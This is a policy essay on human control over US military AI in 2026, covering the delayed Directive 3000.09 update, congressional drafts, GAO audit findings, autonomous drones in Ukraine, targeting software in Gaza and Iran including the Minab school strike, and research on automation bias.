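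Read strictly, this definition would be tougher than Directive 3000.09. Horowitz thinks a missile fired into a jammed area satisfies the directive, although nobody can monitor, correct or recall it. Officials will presumably decide that correction isn't "needed" in such a case. Even on the strict reading, the definition only describes what a machine must make possible, so a commander could have a perfectly controllable weapon and never check what it was doing.

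The administration would rather rely on people than on detailed rules. Trump's memorandum attributes the public's trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the troops. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists clear lines of accountability among the memorandum's aims. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

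This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Commanders have always been accountable for weapons they did not fully understand. A general standard also stays current longer than a technical one, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date within six months. Horowitz, who rewrote the directive under President Biden, isn't especially worried about another rewrite because he trusts the military to care about reliability.

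A chain of command mostly settles who answers for a mistake after it has happened, and in practice nobody may answer. Central Command disciplined no one for the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A chain of command also passes down instructions, including instructions to hurry. The directive's senior reviews let an official refuse to approve a weapon that is not ready. If the chain of command were the only safeguard, that official would not have that power, and the people at the top of the chain want to go faster.

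The same official said the directive maintains that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not say this and never uses the phrase. Colonel Pelini made a similar mistake in 2021. The rule the official described is stricter than the real one. That description may reassure reporters, but legislators cannot hold the department to it.

### The overdue directive

Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, so the new version was due on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December. It may be late, or it may have finished a text that it has not released. Congress would probably know if the directive had changed, because the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text remains in force, so weapons that needed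 two senior reviews a year ago still need them.

Trump also ordered the Pentagon to review the directive every year, whereas the first version lasted just over ten years. A yearly review could let the Pentagon tighten the rules quickly after an accident. It also gives opponents of a requirement a chance to remove it each year, and a developer whose weapon would fail review under the current rules might prefer to wait for next year's version.

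The order sets few requirements for the update's content. The update has to "respect the chain of command", promote "deliberate adoption" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A careful drafter could meet these conditions by keeping the senior reviews and adding staff to speed them up, but abolishing the reviews would also meet them.

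Outside experts want different things from the rewrite. The CSIS analysts want the directive to cover targeting software as well as drones, while Just Security argued for updating the definitions without overhauling them. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned its clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service".

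Senator Ruben Gallego, who served in the Marine Corps, made the military case for caution in his June 12 letter to Hegseth. The first of his six questions was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons or from software that recommends targets. Gallego also pointed out that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights after an accident in a country that hosts its forces, and that an enemy might therefore trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked whether the Pentagon had studied this, and whether it had briefed host governments on the autonomous weapons in their territory.

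Gallego also asked who was responsible for limiting civilian harm from such weapons, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone dedicated to the job. The civilian-protection centre had only nine people left. Gallego wanted answers by June 26. A week after he sent the letter, he told NOTUS he had heard nothing.

### Doctrine and a new command

The Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April, before it had updated the directive. The doctrine contains the clearest written hint so far that people might stop initiating attacks. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, gives one of the fuller summaries of Bloomberg's report on the internal documents. According to that summary, people initiate actions under the present rules, but the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human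 control. The doctrine reportedly cites the speed of future wars and rivals' progress with AI as reasons American forces might come to need fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision came from years of study.

Sputnik has an interest in making American policy sound alarming, and its wording has been translated at least once. If the summary is accurate, the doctrine describes a shift from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The doctrine permits nothing new yet, and a weapon that initiated its own attacks would still have to satisfy the directive. But a program like Maven is not a weapon, so doctrine is one of the few written limits on it. A change in doctrine can therefore affect targeting software more than drones.

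Hegseth has also been reorganising the people who buy and use autonomous weapons. In July he put the department's uncrewed systems under a single manager who reports directly to him (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which he said would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" so that troops, engineers and businesses could adapt drones quickly (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He drew this lesson from Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their drones to get past each other's defences.

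Only Congress can authorise a new command of this kind. The planning memo of November 30 set January 7 as the deadline for sending Trump a nominee for commander. Under the memo, if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so much of the command could start work without a vote, Vincent found.

The new command may put the senior reviews under pressure, although nobody has proposed that it skip them. A command that buys and uses weapons and answers to a secretary who wants to move quickly would have much more influence over reviewers than a single programme office. Michael, one of the three officials at the first review, is also now closely tied to the push for speed. As under secretary for research and engineering, he is overseeing Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that Hegseth announced on the same day as the command. One of the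 project's directors is Palmer Luckey, whose company, Anduril, sells autonomous drones.

### What the auditors found in October

GAO's October 14 audit (GAO-27-107837) gives the best public figures on how the Pentagon carries out its own ethical principles for AI, though it covers Responsible AI in general and not the weapon reviews. In 2022 the department listed 64 tasks needed to turn those principles into tools, training and procedures. In April 2026, 29 were still unfinished. A 2023 memo authorised ten staff, including an AI ethicist, for the CDAO division responsible for this work, but *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three were in post in February 2026. CDAO officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the office was restructuring.

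That office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its chief reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now reports to Michael, an under secretary whose job includes getting new technology into use. A warning from the office that a tool is unsafe must therefore get past him first.

Some of the decline began under Biden. The council in which the services coordinate their work on Responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not meet again until August 2025. Officials attributed the gap to other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. People in four parts of the department told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The council still has no charter, so it could lapse again, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

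GAO also asked ten parts of the department, among them the four largest services, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one AI project each:

| Question about the chosen project | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Did its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
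| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Are there oversight bodies, or steps to set them up? | Nine said yes |

The survey ran from June to August 2025, so these answers describe the department before Hegseth issued his strategy. They cover only ten of the 378 projects the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO warns against generalising from them. The answers are still informative. Nearly every office had a committee or was forming one, but several couldn't answer basic questions about how their project would behave in use. EconoTimes reports that the projects were current through March 2026, so a few of the answers may have improved.

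Some obstacles were practical. The Marine Corps told GAO that the tools for assessing AI did not work on its classified networks, where many of the most sensitive military uses would take place. The Air Force complained that companies would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their models. This complaint differed from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was about whether a supplier may restrict its customer.

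GAO recommended a charter for the council and a staffing plan for the division. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. Neither was complete in late October, and GAO set no date for completing them.

### What Congress could fix in law

Congress has mostly responded with reporting requirements. Besides the annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress when the Deputy Secretary waives the senior reviews. This makes a secret waiver riskier for the official who signs it, since a hostile committee could ask about it at a hearing. But the Deputy Secretary can still waive the reviews, and the public may never learn of it.

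The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on June 10, when it finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, and would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Liang, it also specifies some of what this means. A system would have to:

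- let operators supervise it, and stop it or take manual control
- give them enough data to monitor it
- keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

NOTUS found that the draft does not spell out what human judgment would look like, and Liang describes it as elaborating the principle. Both are right, because the draft's list describes what a machine must make possible, much as Trump's "controllability" does, but leaves open how long an operator has to look at a target. The draft would still be stricter than the directive in one respect. Operators cannot supervise or take control of a radar-hunting drone with no data link, like the Harpy, after launch. Unless lawyers found some flexibility in the final wording, the draft might rule out such weapons, which the directive only sends to review.

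The committee would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a yearly rewrite could no longer abolish it. Keeping the current process would presumably also preserve the Deputy Secretary's waiver. The testing office would have to confirm that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and a new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But Hegseth halved the testing office, and the Pentagon wants to cut its budget by two-thirds, so the testing requirement would have little effect without money to carry it out.

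The draft forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. It would write into law only part of what Trump's June memorandum removed, because Biden's framework also covered the actions that inform and execute a president's decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out.

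The committee also supports autonomous weapons. It urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command more than three months before Hegseth announced his. Two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, proposed the limits, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text, which somewhat weakens the charge that only Trump's opponents want them.

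The House committee's version, which it approved on June 5, gives the Pentagon much more discretion. It would require the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would let it decide the details. If the two chambers settled on the House text, Congress would in effect repeat Trump's order.

The Senate draft had not reached the floor in June, and Liang thought its limits faced an uncertain path. On December 3, lawmakers were still weighing what to put in the bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump’s Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026). Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so some version will probably become law, but it may not include the judgment standard or the nuclear ban. Any proposal that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse,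 and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

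## Does human control survive the pace of war?

A limit on military AI can fail in practice without anyone changing its text. The Senate's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control, but in Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link they would need to do so. In Gaza and Iran, Israeli and American commanders kept people in charge of approving targets, but those people may have had too little time or information to judge what they approved.

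### When jamming cuts the link

An ordinary attack drone sends video by radio to a pilot, who steers it into the target. If the enemy jams the radio, the pilot sees nothing and the drone usually misses. A fibre-optic cable can't be jammed this way and keeps the pilot in control until impact, but its weight reduces the drone's range and the explosive it can carry. The alternative is to let the drone steer itself if the radio link is lost.

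CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) describes how the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood, can strike a target after losing its link to the operator. The operator finds the target on the screen and locks on to it. Software then follows the target by its contrast and movement and corrects the drone's course, even if the link fails. Every mass-produced version has this feature, although the first ones cost only about $300. Russia launched roughly 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000.

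The Molniya homes in on a target that a person chose, so it is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions. Once the link to the operator is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a family walks up to the targeted truck. The software also doesn't recognise what it is following, so it could presumably switch to another vehicle that crosses in front. But a person has already decided whether the truck is military, which is the judgment software is least suited to make.

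A drone that chooses its own target takes over a judgment its operator would otherwise make, though in some operations the two share it. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone had enough AI to keep flying after losing its signal, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by itself.

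| Drone | What a person chooses | What the software does without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | The target, with the option to abort until impact | Nothing, because the cable keeps the link |
| Molniya | One object on the screen | Follows that object and strikes it |
| Spiderweb quadcopters | A group of targets | Steers, picks within the group and detonates |
| Russia's V2U, recent versions | The mission and the area | Searches, selects and strikes |

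### The evidence on the V2U

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence described the V2U, a small Russian drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. Its on-board computer is built around an American Nvidia module and reportedly runs a publicly available object-recognition program. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called the drone a significant step for Russia "if these reports are true".

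The best evidence that the drone works without an operator comes from those Ukraine intercepted in 2025. Drones from June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, according to CSIS. Nobody can pilot a drone like that or confirm its target when it strikes. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, whereas the think tank's earlier paper on definitions said so without qualification.

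The most alarming incident is less certain. In May 2025 a group of seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as autonomous behaviour, but the V2Us that Ukraine examined over the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

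Outsiders can easily misjudge whether a human or AI is steering a drone. One Lancet operator said that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" in the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet strike on a naval drone thought the flight path suggested a human pilot. Nearly all the evidence about the V2U also comes from Ukraine, which has good reason to publicise it, though it would be hard to keep up a false claim that drone after drone lacked a modem.

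It is also unclear how many V2Us Russia uses. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites a Ukrainian commentator's estimate of 30 to 50 flights a day in May 2025, on three parts of the front. That would be roughly 900 to 1,500 flights a month, too many to be just an experiment.

Russia has probably not broken its own rules, since it insists on human responsibility but treats the ability to stop a weapon as optional. An officer who launches a V2U drone towards a town can count as responsible for it, even though he can't see what it finds or stop it.

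### What Ukraine does

Ukrainian forces use much the same homing technology. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI helps their drones recognise targets and navigate the last stretch, but that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that drones on both sides generally still needed an operator to identify the target.

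This evidence shows what Ukrainian forces do more than what their government has promised. It can't show whether they would hold back from using software that worked better. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". That limit is technical and will change as the software improves. In the payoff model, jamming is also the case where each side gains by dropping the approval rule, whatever the other does.

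The fibre-optic drone complicates that argument a little, because it shows that armies can keep human control by accepting shorter range and a smaller payload. Both sides accept those limits when it suits them, but they do it because the cable defeats jamming, and human control is a by-product. If homing software became as reliable as a cable, commanders would have little military reason to carry the extra weight.

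### Twenty seconds a target

The war in Gaza has raised the other problem, in which people stay in charge but hardly use their judgment. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, a program that marks people as suspected militants. According to the passages quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. They did this even though they knew about 10% of the marks were errors.

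Checking only that the target is a man can't catch most of the errors. If the program mistakes a male relative, or a man with only a loose connection to the group, for a militant, the check won't reveal the mistake.

Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, the reported procedure required so little labour that one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. These figures don't measure actual attacks, because the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list.

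The army disputes this account. It did not deny that Lavender exists, but it called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", The Washington Times (2024) reported. It said analysts must independently verify that each target is acceptable under international law and the army's own restrictions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army also rejects "outright" the claim that the tools are part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders have been unable to observe the reviews. The army may have ordered independent checks that some units did not carry out.

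Kahn and colleagues take a third view, that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong and that the results reflected the confidence level Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, a human made the most important decision, but made it once, for thousands of people. Lowering the required level makes the list longer and adds mistakes to it. The officer who later reviews a single name works from that decision and may not know what the required level was.

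### A thousand targets in a day

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command used heavily in the war against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven goes beyond marking names by combining data, identifying possible targets and passing them to commanders. In Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues, it reportedly let senior commanders decide in minutes on information that used to take hours or days to reach them.

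Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools to sift data in seconds and stressed that humans always make the final decision, according to The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*. No published rule specifies how long that decision should take, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover Maven.

The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. Several teams can work at once, and each extra team adds about 86 seconds to the time available for each target.

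| Review teams working at once | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | About 7 minutes |
| 20 | About 29 minutes |
| 83 | About 2 hours |

Central Command hasn't disclosed how many teams it had, so the table gives only a range of possibilities. The table also assumes that all the work took place on the day, which is surely too pessimistic for the start of a planned war, when many targets are buildings that analysts can study for months beforehand.

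Other assumptions are too generous. Keeping twenty teams on duty around the clock takes about sixty teams in three shifts. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they rejected half, twenty teams would have about 14 minutes for each target they reviewed. Strikes also come in waves. If 300 of the 1,000 fell in the first hour, twenty teams would have had four minutes per target, even if they rejected none.

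The calculation also doesn't account for what a reviewer can see. A reviewer can learn far more in half an hour from a fresh satellite image than from rereading the database entry that produced the target. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI reduces the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Lack of time was only part of the problem in the worst known mistake of the war.

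### The school in Minab

On the first morning, at least two missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that the missiles killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. Other counts go up to 175.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still listed the building as part of a military base, an error that was already years old. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates from that entry without checking it against current images. A check would have had a fair chance of catching the error, because the school was painted in bright colours and had been on the internet for years.

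People had also warned of the problem. According to a letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026), an analyst questioned the assessment as early as 2019, but officials kept revalidating the building as a target. Three sources told CNN that officers had ignored or bypassed repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the Los Angeles Times found the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

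Humans were in this loop for about seven years, and more than one of them had the right answer. Requiring a person to approve every strike would not have saved the school, but a rule that someone must first check the building against recent images probably would have.

It is harder to say how much AI contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and his headline overstates the finding, since AI was one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

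Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans rather than AI, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Lawfare places the Minab strike in a series of mistaken American strikes, including one in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, and argues that the use of AI is not the real problem.

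These accounts can be reconciled. A program that reads a wrong label will recommend the wrong building quickly and without malfunctioning. The people who failed to correct the label are to blame for the error, and the software may have removed the hours in which an analyst might have opened a recent image. But analysts had repeatedly revalidated the target when they had plenty of time, so they might well have approved it without Maven too.

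Staff cuts probably made such mistakes harder to catch. Hegseth shrank the Pentagon's main centre for civilian protection. He also cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times, which cites Politico. The team works mostly after strikes, so the cut may have mattered more for the rest of the war than for the first morning.

The Pentagon had not released its findings on the attack by November 26, Newsweek reports. According to Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. A UN mission has since found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He is very likely right, and if so, having a human make the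 final decision was not a sufficient safeguard.

### Do soldiers trust the machine too much?

Many critics attribute cases like these to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right. Until recently, very few experiments on either tendency had military participants, and the new ones mostly find less automation bias than critics expected.

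The largest study is *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants read about possible strikes and decided whether to approve them.

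*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many bystanders were likely to die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

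One limitation is that the experiment measured how people respond to a source, and a reviewer who distrusts software in general can still miss a particular error. Another is that its participants had not been awake for 20 hours and had no superior demanding more targets. If Lavender's reviewers were as hasty as Abraham's sources say, the cause was probably a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and fatigue, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. An experiment can rule out automation bias without telling us much about the effects of pressure and fatigue.

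In the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, cadets and civilians identified aircraft with an adviser's help. In rounds where they could verify the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, respectively. Training may therefore make people better at resisting bad recommendations without making them better at accepting good ones. The researchers acknowledge that some of those rejections may reflect participants' confidence in their first answer.

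The design of the West Point study did not allow a test of the other kind of automation bias, which is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. That kind best fits Minab, where the software apparently gave no warning.

An Australian project put participants in realistic simulations where they had to decide whether to use lethal force, and monitored what they did. The Australian Army Research Centre published the results, which suggest that people working with an AI tool sometimes ignore its data. That would reduce the danger of blind trust, but armed forces also couldn't count on the tool to prevent mistakes.

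Maven's users may still become less watchful as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind with automation that is nearly always right than with automation whose accuracy varies. Soviet officers, by contrast, doubted their early-warning satellites partly because the satellites were so unreliable. Individual bias may also not be the main danger. If an army orders its officers to accept the software's list, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender, even a sceptical officer who shows no bias in a psychological test will approve the names.

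Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the original version of the aircraft task with 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew a lot. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to extend Maven to every service by September, which would give it many new users who know only a little about AI.

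### Can faster tools leave more time to check?

Defenders of these systems argue that speed can improve human control. If software does the sorting, people can spend their time on questions that need judgment, such as whether an attack is lawful. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes this as what happens "in a perfect world". The reasoning is sound. If software cut the time an analyst needs to prepare a target from an hour to five minutes, the analyst could use the other 55 minutes to look for reasons not to strike.

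Software can also do some of the checking. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review, according to The Decoder. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab, which was easy to find online. It would also take little effort to run on every target, and fatigue wouldn't affect it.

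After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The tighter procedures are a limit the command imposed on itself during a war, after a disaster, much as American commanders restricted the Army's Patriot batteries in 2003. They also fit Admiral Bradley's view that commanders need confidence in a tool before they rely on it, though here the confidence came before the check.

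To work, the new checks need information independent of the database that supplied the target, such as a recent image. In the Patriot shootdowns, several people confirmed each other's mistake because they all relied on the same faulty information. A program that checks a target against the database it came from would do the same, only faster. Someone also needs the authority to stop a strike when the independent source contradicts the database. At Minab, an analyst objected, but apparently no procedure required anyone to act on the objection.

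The evidence that AI tools save time is stronger than the evidence that armed forces use that time for checking. In Iran, the saved time seems to have gone largely into striking more targets, while the Pentagon was cutting the staff who study civilian harm. Commanders could have chosen otherwise, since the software would work just as well with 300 targets a day and three times as long for each.

Shereshevsky worries that AI targeting could greatly increase civilian deaths even if every approval is careful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find them all. He compares a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If each strike lawfully killed a few bystanders, the total could be enormous without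 any officer having broken a rule.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter rules for strikes that rely on such software. One would presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. He also isn't sure that removing the software would make a bitter urban war much less destructive, since an army determined to strike everything it lawfully could might hire more analysts.
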